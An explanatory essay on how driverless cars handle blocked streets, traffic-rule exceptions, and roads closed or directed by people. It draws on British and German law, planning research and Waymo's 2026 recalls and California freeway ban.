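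People also behave differently towards robots. According to Caltech's account of the work, passers-by mostly ignored a robot that moved with purpose, but when it paused, some began to harass it, and a crowd could gather and stop it from setting off again.

Brooks predicted a related problem for driverless cars in an earlier essay. At busy crossings in Cambridge, pedestrians who notice a patient driver will often hold back and wave the car through. They expect the driver to respond, and Brooks thought they might soon stop doing this for a car that didn't, leaving it stuck for hours. Others might tease it by pretending to step off the kerb, which they don't try with human drivers. If he is right, a model trained on encounters between humans will predict more cooperation than a driverless car gets.

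With the bin, joint prediction would help only because oncoming drivers might make room. A planner that accounts for this could edge the car out, check whether the next driver slows, and go in a much shorter gap than it would otherwise require.

### Turning back

If the car can't pass, it can leave the way it came. A route planner can easily mark the blocked stretch as unusable and compute another route, but getting the car onto that route is difficult.

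The street in the bin example is 6 metres wide, with two 3-metre lanes. A 4.7-metre car turning around there has 1.3 metres to spare when it is squarely across the road, so it has to shuffle back and forth, blocking both lanes instead of one. The alternative is to reverse to the last junction. A driverless car has an advantage over a human driver in reversing, since its sensors cover every direction. But a van behind the car hides anything further back, and at the junction the car would be backing into cross traffic.

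The van may also be in the way. If traffic on the car's own side is also 300 vehicles an hour, arriving at random, the chance that nobody has pulled up behind the car is 37% after 12 seconds and 8% after 30. By the time the car has waited long enough to suspect a lasting blockage, another vehicle is probably blocking its way out. A human driver can get out and ask the people behind to back up, or wave them back.

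A blocked one-way street leaves a car with no legal way out. When Brooks found both ways out of his street barred, he drove against the traffic. He pointed out that a fleet of empty cars in the same situation would either pile up at the junction or each break the law. A map would show only how far they had to drive in the wrong direction. The first car can warn the rest of the fleet to avoid the street, provided that someone or something also reports when the road reopens.

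Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, was much more optimistic about narrow roads. In Robohub's *Meeting on a narrow road* (2015), he argued that computers should do better than people when two cars meet where there is no room to pass. The map gives the width of the road at every point and shows the nearest passing place. The cars can adjust their speeds to meet there, or one can back up quickly and accurately. The company doesn't send its cars to roads that are too hard for them.

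A British reader called Harry objected in the comments on the original version of *Meeting on a narrow road* that his 18-mile commute had at least ten single-lane stretches, often with a local custom about who goes first. Templeton replied that people could record the customs in the map, and that the computer would have to work things out itself only when a change in the road had made the map wrong, which he thought was fairly rare. This is a good answer for narrow roads, because they stay narrow. But a bin in the road makes the map wrong, and a company can't avoid the streets where this happens, since a bin could blow over on any street that has them.

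### Does experience close the gap?

So far the car has had trouble with a bin, an ordinary obstruction. Sceptics argue more broadly that new kinds of obstruction that driverless cars can't handle will keep appearing, however many the developers deal with. Marcus writes in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes* that the more complicated a domain is, the more unanticipated outliers it tends to contain. Brooks reached much the same view from his own neighbourhood, which gave him enough puzzles for an essay. He expected many others in the thousands or perhaps millions of neighbourhoods elsewhere.

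Optimists reply that a car doesn't need to have encountered an obstruction before if its software can generalise. A learned driving model trains on recordings of driving and produces a path directly, so developers don't have to write a rule for bins. Simulation lets them take one recorded street and place the bin in a thousand positions, with different winds and oncoming cars. Vision-language models, which learn from images and text, add knowledge from outside driving, such as the fact that removal vans tend to stay for hours.

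The questions and answers in *DriveFoundry* are a small example of that last idea. They separate what the camera shows from what might be hidden, which a detector with 19 categories can't do. But a model that can list the possible reasons for a stop may still fail to choose the right action in time, and a single scene can't show how often it would choose correctly. Simulation can produce endless variations on a bin in the road, but only after a person or another model has supplied that scenario.

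Formal tests have a similar limit. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports tests of Autoware, an open-source driving system, at changing traffic lights. The system had no collisions in 119 runs, and its 98 decisions to stop and 21 decisions to go on all fell within the normal range. However, every time it stopped, it stopped past the line, by a median of 97 centimetres. Even if the runs were independent, 119 without a collision would only rule out a collision rate above about 2.5% per run, at 95% confidence. The testers also designed every case in advance, so the result can't show what the system would do in a situation they hadn't thought of.

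Experience on public roads is better evidence. Templeton argued in 2015 that newcomers hardly ever think of a scenario that developers have missed, partly because Google's cars had already driven over a million miles looking for such scenarios. Waymo has since claimed 127 million miles without a human driver, according to BGR's *Waymo Still Thinks It Can Make Your Streets Safer*. The company also reports a low rate of serious crashes, but that rate doesn't count a robotaxi that stops gently and blocks a street for an hour. CNN's investigation of Waymo, as reported by Maxwell (2026) in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, found that the cars may well reduce many of the risks of human driving but also create new problems for city agencies and emergency crews.

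A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 left traffic lights dark over large parts of the city, and stationary Waymos blocked many junctions. Brooks (2026) writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that they seemed to be waiting for green lights that never came. He also quotes Waymo's explanation that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and got through more than 7,000 of them that day. According to Waymo, the cars sometimes request confirmation from a human, and these requests piled up. If Waymo is right, the software had generalised well enough, but the company had not prepared for a large part of the fleet meeting the same familiar problem at once. Testing one car at one dark junction would not have revealed the risk of a backlog.

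The crowds and blocked junctions at San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks were also nothing new by themselves. Some people were stuck behind Waymos for more than three hours that night, Entrepreneur reported, though the company had had half a year to learn from the power cut.

Reports like these have become more frequent, but the cars could still be improving. Waymo's fleet has quintupled, so even if each car now got stuck half as often as before, the city would still have two and a half times as many stuck cars. Telling whether the cars are improving requires knowing how the number of blockages per mile has changed over time, and neither the crash figures nor the news stories include that.

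A stronger point for the sceptics is that some known problems have continued after attempts to fix them. Between 1 October and 6 November 2026, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes at least eight times. On 6 November the company updated its software to reduce the risk. Within days, according to Wilkins, three more cars drove into lanes closed with cones. Hawkins (2026), in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles*, likewise notes that a software fix has not always solved the problem. The update may have prevented other incidents, but Waymo had not eliminated the problem even after at least eight known cases.

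Sceptics, however, have had to concede some points. In his essay on edge cases, Brooks expected it to be a very long time before cars with nobody in them drove around the streets, but thousands now do. In his 2026 scorecard he grants that Waymo has a chance of succeeding, and says the key measure will be how often a human has to intervene, because that will decide whether the business makes money.

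How often cars get stuck seems a better test than whether new kinds of obstruction will run out. They almost certainly won't, but they may become rare enough for people to deal with the remainder. Suppose 4,000 robotaxis each drive 200 miles a day, and the fleet averages one blockage it can't resolve every 10,000 miles. That makes 80 stuck cars a day. If better software cuts the rate to a tenth, there will be eight a day, which is manageable unless they all get stuck in the same street on the same evening.

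## Breaking a traffic rule to get past

Suppose the bin lies across the lane of a British street, nothing is coming the other way, and the road has a double white line down the centre, with the line nearer the car solid. The obvious way past is to cross that line. The texts a developer might read differ on whether this breaks a rule.

### Is crossing the line lawful?

The Highway Code is Britain's official handbook for road users. Under rule 129, in its section *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, drivers must not cross or straddle the solid line unless it is safe and they need to enter a property or a side road. They may also cross it, if necessary and if the road is clear, to pass a stationary vehicle, or to overtake a cyclist, a horse or a road maintenance vehicle moving at 10 mph or less, but not to pass a bin.

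The handbook's summary of the law is incomplete here. Under Schedule 9 of *The Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions 2016*, a driver may also cross the line, if it is safe and necessary, to avoid an accident, to follow a police officer's direction, or "owing to circumstances outside the control of the driver". The wind blew the bin into the road, which was outside the driver's control. On the plain wording, crossing is therefore lawful if it is safe and necessary, though a court could read the exception more narrowly.

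Neither condition is easy to program. Rule 166 in *Using the road*, another part of the Highway Code, says drivers should not overtake where they can't see far enough ahead, such as near a bend or the brow of a hill. The same limit makes sense for passing a bin. Necessity is harder to define. A human driver could get out and roll the bin onto the pavement, so someone might argue that crossing wasn't necessary. An empty robotaxi can't do that, so it has a stronger case for crossing than a human driver does.

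The bin's width also matters. The car can squeeze past a 60-centimetre bin within its lane, but a planner that is set to leave half a metre of clearance would take it 10 centimetres over the line. Whether the car needs to cross the line depends on how much room a driver ought to leave, and the regulations don't give a figure.

Waiting behind the bin is also legal only under an exception. On a road with one lane in each direction, the 2016 regulations ban stopping anywhere along a double white line, unless circumstances outside the control of the person in charge prevent the vehicle from proceeding. This exemption covers the car while oncoming traffic fills the other lane. Once that lane is clear and crossing is lawful, it is hard to argue that the bin still prevents the car from proceeding, so on this reading a car that keeps waiting out of caution is breaking the law.

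Mounting the pavement is much harder to justify, because Rule 145 of the Highway Code allows it only for lawful access to property or in an emergency. A bin on a quiet street is unlikely to count as an emergency.

### What written rules leave to the driver

Some exceptions depend on things a car can measure, such as whether the horse ahead is moving at more than 10 miles an hour. A car can't measure "safe", "necessary" or "emergency" in the same way, but legislators need such words because they can't list everything that might blow into a road. A developer who programmed only the list in rule 129 would produce a car that passes a parked van but waits indefinitely behind a bin in the same spot, even though the vague exception covers the bin.

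Drivers also rely on small breaches that hardly anyone minds. Brooks's gentle toot at a texting driver would be illegal in Britain if his own car was stationary, because rule 112 bans using the horn then unless another road user poses a danger. Rule 110 allows drivers to flash their headlights only to show that they are there, but many flash them to let somebody through. Under rule 111, drivers should never assume that a flash is an invitation. So if an oncoming driver stops and flashes to let the robotaxi out past the bin, the robotaxi should not treat the flash as permission, although a human driver probably would.

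Tolerated breaches are hard to build into software because nobody has written them down. People learn them by driving, and how much the police tolerate varies with the place and the officer. Engineers have tried several ways of giving software some of this leeway.

### Writing the exceptions down

The most direct way to let a driverless car break a traffic rule is to write each permitted breach as a rule. Philippe Morignot and Fawzi Nashashibi did this in *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance*, the 2012 paper with the unloading truck and the broken-down car. In computing, an ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate. Theirs contains cars, lanes, lines and pavements, and a list of illegal moves. They found no existing ontology for relaxing traffic rules, so they based theirs on the driving experience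 of people in their laboratory.

Morignot and Nashashibi's main rule is roughly that car A moves into another lane if it has stopped behind car B, a line separates the two lanes, the other lane is clear, moving there is illegal, and A's "driver emotion" is "Nervous". "Nervous" means only that the permitted waiting time has run out, while "Relaxed" keeps the car where it is. Another program would have to time the wait, and they left its length to cognitive psychology.

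The rule worked in the example, and the software handled both cases in 389 milliseconds. But the rule applies only when the obstacle ahead is a car (the unloading truck counts as one), so a bin would not trigger it. Rule 129 has the same gap. A second rule, for driving on the pavement, has a more serious fault. Unlike the rule for using the other lane, it doesn't require the pavement to be clear, so a car following it literally could drive at a pedestrian.

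At least anyone who reads the rules can find these faults, but each correction covers only one more case. The software also has to treat every fact as either true or false, so it can't represent a lane as probably clear.

### Ranking the rules

A second approach accepts that rules will conflict and puts them in order of importance. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Sushant Veer and colleagues at NVIDIA and several universities, uses six rules for its blocked-lane tests. From most to least important, they are:

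1. Do not collide.
2. Do not cross a solid lane line.
3. Do not cross a dashed lane line.
4. Line up with the lane by the end of the plan.
5. Drive at 2 metres per second or more.
6. Drive at 15 metres per second or less.

A path that satisfies a more important rule ranks above any path that breaks it, no matter how many lesser rules the other path satisfies. The car that could stop in time therefore stopped instead of changing lanes, because stopping broke only the minimum speed rule.

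With six rules there are 64 combinations of satisfied and broken rules, and a planner that checked each one separately would be slow. Veer and colleagues therefore turn the ranking into a single score. If there are N rules and a is any number greater than 2, then

score = sum over all rules i of a^(N − i + 1) × sᵢ, plus the average margin,

where sᵢ is 1 if the path satisfies rule i and 0 if it doesn't. The margin measures how comfortably a path satisfies a rule or how badly it breaks one. Because a is greater than 2, each rule is worth more than all the rules below it put together. The average margin is too small to overturn a difference in rank, so it only decides between paths that satisfy the same rules.

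The planner generates 7,776 rough paths from combinations of braking, accelerating and steering, picks the one with the highest score, and then adjusts it to raise the score further. The adjustment uses a smooth curve instead of the abrupt jump between 0 and 1, so that the software can detect whether a slight change brings the path closer to satisfying a rule. The whole process takes about a tenth of a second. However, these were simulations in which the planner was given the other vehicles' movements in advance.

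The bin example needs only four rules. Suppose that, in order of priority, they are to avoid collisions, stay off the pavement, stay on the correct side of the solid line, and keep moving. With a set to 3, they are worth 81, 27, 9 and 3 points. The table leaves out the small margin term and assumes that all three options avoid a collision.

| Option | Rule broken | Score with the line above progress | Score with progress above the line |
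|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Keep moving | 117 | 111 |
| Cross the line | Stay on the correct side of the line | 111 | 117 |
| Mount the pavement | Stay off the pavement | 93 | 93 |

With the first order, the car waits for as long as the bin is there. If the last two rules are swapped, it crosses as soon as the road is clear, even when it has only come up behind a queue. Neither order makes the car wait a while and then go round, the way a human driver does.

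One remedy is to change the rule about progress to "do not stand behind an obstruction for more than a minute" and rank it above the rule against crossing the line. For the first minute, waiting breaks no rule and scores 120, while crossing scores 117, so the car waits. After that, waiting scores 111, so the car crosses. The ranking now gives a sensible result, but only because someone chose a one-minute limit.

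### Why a strict ranking needs thresholds

In the table, a path either satisfies or breaks the rule "do not collide", but in real traffic every path carries some risk of collision. Suppose the chance of a collision is 9 in 10 million if the car waits and 10 in 10 million if it crosses. If the top rule is to make a collision as unlikely as possible, the car will wait however long the delay, because delay ranks lower. The same is true for nearly any manoeuvre that breaks a traffic rule to get past something, since moving usually carries a little more risk than standing still.

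The strict ranking would also send the car over the line at once if the software estimated a slightly higher risk for waiting, perhaps because a car behind might run into it. It would send the car onto the pavement if the estimated risk there were lowest by one in a billion. Tiny differences between uncertain estimates would settle every case, so the rules below the first would hardly ever matter.

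The top rule therefore needs a threshold, so that any path with a low enough risk counts as safe and the other rules can determine the choice among safe paths. Veer and colleagues already use a threshold in their blocked-lane tests, where a path satisfies the collision rule if the car's position stays outside a box 10 metres long and 4 metres wide around each other vehicle. A path just outside the box satisfies the rule as fully as one much further away, although the margin term still favours the more distant path.

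A robotaxi company's choice of threshold has a downside. The earlier example had 4,000 robotaxis and 80 unresolved blockages a day. Suppose each blockage ends with the car crossing a solid line at exactly the highest risk the company allows.

| Highest collision risk allowed per crossing | Expected time between collisions |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 3 years 5 months |
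| 1 in 10 million | About 340 years |

A car held to the standard in the last row might seldom find a gap it could accept. The company could also find it very hard to show that its cars meet that standard. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, it would need about 300,000 crossings without a collision, which would take this fleet more than ten years. Simulation could supply many more crossings, but the result would depend on how realistically the simulated drivers behaved.

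The severity of the collisions also matters. Touching wing mirrors at walking pace is far less serious than hitting a motorcyclist who was hidden by a bend. Engineers can calculate the consequences of a threshold, but they can't determine by calculation alone how many minor collisions are worth accepting to keep a street open.

Another weakness of a fixed order is that the right choice can depend on who is waiting. If an ambulance on an emergency call is stuck behind the car and the pavement is empty, pulling onto the pavement may be best, and the exception for emergencies in rule 145 might cover it. A developer could add a rule against blocking ambulances and rank it above the pavement rule, but somebody has to think of each such case beforehand.

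### Reasoning about rules in language

Vision-language models might get around this problem. In principle, one could read the exception for circumstances outside the driver's control and infer that it covers a bin, even if no programmer had mentioned bins. A test of this ability would have to include cases where rules conflict.

In *DriveCombo*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind with about 70,000 multiple-choice questions based on the driving rules of five countries. They split each country's rules into single statements about what a driver must, may or must not do in a given situation, and paired statements about the same type of action. A language model checked whether both could apply at the same place and time. Other software turned the pairs into scenes in a driving simulator, and the models being tested received four images of each scene with the question. People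 reviewed the weaker results at each stage.

The questions come in five levels of difficulty. The table gives the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5 pro, which scored highest on the hardest level among the 14 models tested. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%.

| Level | What the question involves | With images | With a written description instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One rule | 86.9% | 89.2% |
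| 2 | Two fixed rules, such as signs or speed limits | 83.7% | 87.0% |
| 3 | Two rules about other road users | 72.1% | 77.5% |
| 4 | One rule of each type | 69.8% | 75.8% |
| 5 | One rule that requires an action and one that forbids it | 44.2% | 47.4% |

Thirty human drivers answered a sample of 100 questions from each level and got more than 98% right. Replacing the images with text improved GPT-5 pro's score on the conflicts by only about three percentage points, so most of its difficulty was with reasoning rather than recognising what was in the scene. For GPT-5 pro and one of the larger open models, accuracy fell by more than 20 points when a question involved four or five rules instead of two.

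An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 35.0% on the conflicts at first. Making it reason step by step and look up the relevant rules raised this to 40.9%, and training it on the benchmark's own questions raised it to 60.2%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores may be a poor guide to what a developer could put in a car at the end of 2026.

The test also leaves out much of the bin problem. Ma and colleagues derived the right answer to each conflict from a principle of priority, for which they cite Chinese traffic law, so a high score shows agreement with a ranking that people had already chosen. A car behind a bin also has to come up with its own options and decide whether a particular gap in the traffic is long enough. The test covers neither, because its questions are multiple choice and about rules.

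A driving model trained on recordings of human drivers can pick up tolerated breaches of traffic rules without anyone deciding that it should. From the same recordings, it might learn both to go round a bin sensibly and to roll through stop signs.

### Who holds the discretion

Germany's Road Traffic Act leaves the decision to break a traffic rule to a human. Under sections 1d to 1f, which took effect in 2021, a car without a driver must be able to follow the traffic rules by itself. If it could continue only by breaking one, it must stop in the safest place it can and switch on its hazard lights. It then proposes manoeuvres to a technical supervisor and sends data about the situation. The supervisor, who must be a person rather than a company or a program, may approve a manoeuvre if there is enough data to make a judgement and the manoeuvre wouldn't endanger traffic. If the supervisor specifies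 a manoeuvre that would put people in danger, the car must stop instead of carrying it out.

The car has to ask only if going on would break the law, so its software must first judge whether a legal exception applies. Where the law has an exception like the British one for circumstances outside the driver's control, a car could pass the bin without asking. A car that wrongly concluded that an exception applied would also go ahead without asking, and the supervisor would have no chance to refuse.

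In British law, the main decision comes earlier, when the government authorises a type of vehicle. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires that a vehicle be able to travel autonomously "safely and legally". The transport secretary must judge safety with the help of a statement of safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The government's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), contains a draft. The consultation was due to close on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

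The draft sets the standard at the level of a careful and competent driver. That is above the average driver, who may be tired, distracted or drunk. Some people wanted a higher standard, but the government objected that nobody had defined one and that a stricter British rule could delay deployment. Participants in government workshops also found "careful and competent" ambiguous, and suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete standard for automated lane-keeping systems, which would have to match a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

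The most relevant of the draft's ten principles for the bin is the first, that self-driving vehicles should follow both traffic law and the Highway Code, including road markings. But the regulations let the car cross the line to pass a bin, while rule 129 of the Code doesn't mention this. The car should presumably follow the regulations, because they are the law and the Code is a summary, but the draft doesn't address this.

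Even careful and competent human drivers commit some of the tolerated breaches, such as sounding the horn at a parked van from a stationary car. Programming a car to do this would mean programming it to break the law, which is hard to reconcile with a requirement to drive legally. The tenth principle also counts against it, since developers who use data from human drivers should use drivers who follow the rules. None of the ten principles mentions keeping traffic moving, so a car that stops too readily could only break a more general rule, such as the law against driving without reasonable consideration for others.

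In Britain, the developer decides how the software applies "safe" and "necessary", the transport secretary decides whether the result is good enough, and the car drives accordingly. In Germany, a supervisor judges each manoeuvre individually and can see the actual bin, but the car has to wait for the supervisor's decision.

### Should machines break rules at all?

The case for allowing it is that a car sometimes can't obey every rule. When the delivery truck blocks the lane beside a double yellow line, a car that may never cross the line obstructs traffic. Morignot and Nashashibi add that nobody would blame a driver for crossing safely after a reasonable wait, and that a police officer might even order it. If a careful and competent person would cross, a car that can't falls short of the British standard in one respect, however few crashes it has.

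The best argument against letting driverless cars break a traffic rule to get past an obstruction is that a company's mistake can endanger more people than a single driver's. If the company sets the threshold for crossing a solid line wrongly, one update sends the mistake to its whole fleet, and the cars may repeat it many times before anyone notices the pattern.

Police also tend to excuse human drivers after the event, once an officer has seen what happened and heard the reason. A company that programs a car to break a rule decides beforehand, for streets its engineers may never have seen. It also has a financial motive, since it earns more when trips are shorter. Other road users depend on the rules too, as when someone coming round a bend relies on the solid line to keep oncoming cars out of the lane.

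Legislators can meet part of this objection by turning a tolerated breach into a written exception, as Britain has done for circumstances outside the driver's control. The car can then pass a bin legally, and a public authority has chosen the wording. The developer still chooses how much risk is acceptable and how long the car waits. A regulator could reasonably ask for both figures before authorising the car, since they determine what it does at the bin much more than the word "necessary" does.

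Some ways of getting past an obstruction have no such exception. Rule 143 of the Highway Code requires traffic on a one-way street to go in the direction on the signs, so Brooks would also have broken the law in Britain by driving the wrong way out of his blocked street. The case for the German arrangement is stronger here, because these situations should be rarer than bins blocking the way, and whether it is safe to drive the wrong way depends on local details that a person can check. However, the car and any ambulance behind it have to wait until the supervisor answers.

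## Roads closed or directed by people

British regulations let drivers cross a solid line when a police officer directs them to. If an officer waves traffic over the line to get around a bin in the road, a robotaxi has to understand the signal rather than work out whether crossing is necessary. An officer could also stop the car with a raised hand, even if nothing is blocking the street.

When only an instruction keeps drivers out of a lane, the lane may be clear for hundreds of metres. A planner that looked only for a collision-free path would find a very good one there, because other drivers are staying out of it.

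To obey the instruction, the software has to detect the signal, judge whether the person behind it has authority, work out what it requires of this particular car, and keep obeying when the signal is out of sight. The table applies these four steps to an officer's hand signal, a line of cones, and a police car that weaves across a freeway to hold traffic back.

| | Hand signal | Line of cones | Weaving police car |
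|---|---|---|---|
| What to detect | An arm movement lasting a second or so | Many small objects that form one boundary | A slow path from lane to lane, with lights flashing |
| Evidence of authority | Uniform, position in the road, other drivers' obedience | Signs and works vehicles nearby, since whoever placed the cones may have left | Police markings and lights |
| What it requires | Stop, go or turn, but perhaps only of one lane | Stay on the open side | Stay behind and match its speed |
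| How long it lasts | Until a new signal, even if a lorry hides the officer | To the end of the line, even where a cone is missing | Until the police car stops weaving, even while it is on the far side |

### From a signal to an instruction

Gesture software commonly locates a person's shoulders, elbows and wrists in each camera image and classifies how they move. It needs the movement because a raised forearm in a single image could belong to an officer stopping traffic, an officer beckoning, or someone hailing a taxi. It also has to work out who the gesture is for. If an officer 30 metres away points at one of two lanes that are 3 metres apart, the directions from the officer to the two lanes differ by only about 6 degrees.

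A cone is easier to detect than a gesture, but a single cone doesn't mark out a lane. If cones stand 20 metres apart, a car doing 65 miles an hour passes one every 0.7 seconds, and each gap is more than four car lengths, so the car could easily drive between them. If a lorry has knocked one over, the gap is 40 metres. The software can't assume that every wide gap is an accident, because road crews also leave gaps on purpose for exits and for their own vehicles.

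Koopman, an outsider to Waymo, thinks its cars have trouble with details such as a gap between two cones because the company has moved to a learned, "end-to-end" driving model. Such a model can make mistakes when something familiar appears in an unusual context, according to his remarks to The Verge, reported in Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*.

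In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes what Californians call a traffic break or a rolling roadblock. One or more Highway Patrol cars join the freeway, switch on their lights and zigzag slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, usually to give crews time to clear debris or a crash further on. Hogan didn't know what a traffic break was when he moved to California, and his first one confused him. He slowed down and stayed behind anyway, because he figured that a police officer swerving across the road with lights on probably didn't want to be passed.

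Software that classified a weaving police car as an ordinary slow vehicle would have a reason to overtake it. Suppose the police car moves at 30 miles an hour and takes 10 seconds to swing from one side of the road to the other. A robotaxi at 65 needs less than 3 seconds to get from 30 metres behind it to 10 metres in front. Each swing leaves a lane empty for long enough to pass, so the planner will keep finding a way past. Detecting the flashing lights isn't enough, because the right response depends on what the police car is doing. Drivers should let it through when it comes up behind them with its lights on, give it room when it is parked at the roadside, and stay back when it weaves in front of them.

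### Who may direct traffic

Under rule 105 of the Highway Code, British drivers must obey signals from police officers, traffic officers and traffic wardens, and school crossing patrols' signs. On camera, a helpful resident in a yellow vest may look much like one of these officials. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer.

A developer could require stronger evidence for some orders than for others. Obeying a false order to stop usually only delays the car, while obeying a false order to go may put it in front of crossing traffic. The car could therefore stop for almost anyone, but pass a red light only for a person it had identified with high confidence. A prankster could then hold the car in place with a raised palm, the sort of teasing that Brooks predicted. The car might also ignore a real officer in a dark raincoat who was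 waving it out of the way.

An officer with undoubted authority may also order a driverless car to do something it isn't allowed to do. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), which explains the department's proposed rules, addresses this for heavy driverless lorries, which the Highway Patrol, the state transport department or a local authority may send on temporary routes that would otherwise be illegal for vehicles of their size. Hogan raises the same difficulty for a robotaxi whose detour leads onto a highway it may not use. California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026, so although a human driver would follow an officer's signal to go up a ramp, an empty Waymo that did so would now break the state's order.

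### Obeying an officer the car can't see

AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that on 8 May 2026 a Waymo came to a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. According to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, the car recognised the signal to stop and stopped before the line, but vehicles crossing the junction then hid the officer. Once the road ahead looked clear, the car set off without being told to go and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. Waymo concluded that its software had not kept the officer's instruction in force while the officer was out of sight, and found no other collision with this cause.

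The car crashed even though it had detected, accepted and correctly interpreted the signal. Tracking software has good reason to drop people it hasn't detected for a while, since otherwise it would keep tracking pedestrians who had left the street. But an order still applies when a lorry blocks the car's view of the person who gave it.

Suppose an officer holds each stream of traffic for 40 seconds on average, with the same chance of releasing it at any moment, and a lorry hides the officer for 5 seconds. The chance that the officer has released the car in that time is

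1 − e^(−5/40), or about 12%.

In the other 88% of cases the order still applies, and waiting for the officer to reappear takes only a few seconds. The crossing vehicles blocked the view, but they were also evidence that the order still applied, because the officer had probably stopped the robotaxi to let them through.

An officer's order to stop can't last for ever. If the officer walks away behind a bus, a car that waits for a signal to go will block the junction until somebody intervenes. Developers therefore have to specify what else can end the order, such as the traffic lights coming back into use or the cars in the next lane moving off. Either cue can mislead. For example, the officer may have released only the next lane.

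Waymo began sending out a correction in mid-September, AutoSpies reported. It finished on 6 November, six months after the collision, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Waymo had already had trouble with cars that stopped correctly but left too soon. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company described cars that stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, then set off again before the signal had ended. The cause may have been different, since the filing doesn't describe anything hiding the bus. The Straits Times reported that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether Waymo's fix had worked, because most of the violations took place after the company said it had deployed the fix.

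### Thirteen cars in closed lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its first documented series of failures at closures came the following spring. According to the company's recall filing, one car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign on 11 April 2026 and into a construction zone that was already on the road authority's plans. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it introduced measures to improve how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way, and the company restricted freeway driving again the next day.

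Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding in a Waymo that month when it drove through roadworks. According to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, he said there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up. Police chased it, and it eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

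Waymo told NHTSA that in the May incidents its cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Suppose a lorry drifts towards the robotaxi as two lanes merge, and the only empty space is behind the cones. A planner that ranks distance from the lorry above staying out of the closed lane will steer between the cones. That might be right for a second or two, if the car then slowed down and came back out, but the defect Waymo reported was that cars could enter a construction zone and drive through it "at speed".

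Twelve of the 13 incidents happened on two dates. Human drivers also miss ramp closure signs, but the next driver may still notice them. Cars with the same software are likely to repeat one another's mistakes unless the first car reports the closure, or its own error, to the rest. The filing doesn't show whether several cars entered at the same spot.

On 8 June, Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,871 cars, all those with the fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a human driver. Between 16 and 29 June, the company sent them software meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority, and slow the car whenever it might be in one. The update also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles in such zones and gave remote staff more ways to help. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June, before every car had the update. Freeway rides for paying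 passengers did not resume until 29 July, in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

### California's freeway ban

Tiền Phong reported that Waymo's cars entered lanes that people had closed with cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles eight times in October and early November. Waymo tried to correct the problem on 6 November, but three more incursions followed on 9 November. Wilkins called the correction a software update, while Tiền Phong and Clubic both describe it as a change to where the cars could drive. If Tiền Phong and Clubic are right, Waymo was trying to keep its cars away from closures, and the three later incursions are evidence that it didn't know where all the closures were. They are weaker evidence about whether its recognition software had improved.

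Also on 6 November, a Waymo came up behind a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco and tried to pass the Highway Patrol. Footage shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked the shoulder too (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

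Clubic noted that a human driver could lose their licence for this. California's DMV can impose a comparable sanction on companies under rules it adopted in April 2026, which allow it to restrict a fleet's size, speed or location when public safety requires it. On 11 November it barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state, though the order did not become public until 17 November.

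The department said it imposed the ban because the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety due to recurring incursions" into zones with workers and equipment present, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It cited the traffic break and three cars that had entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter dates the Burlingame incident to 5 November, so these may or may not be the three cars that Waymo listed for 9 November. The department also noted that the new incidents came after an earlier restriction and corrective action. It will consider lifting the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

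Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets too, affecting Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It kept testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. On 19 November it filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where people direct traffic, and announced both the next day. Each covered 4,488 cars across the fifth and sixth generations of the system. The hand-signal correction was already in place. Rivers reported that, as of 30 November, Waymo still had no final remedy for closed lanes. The interim measure was to keep the cars off freeways altogether.

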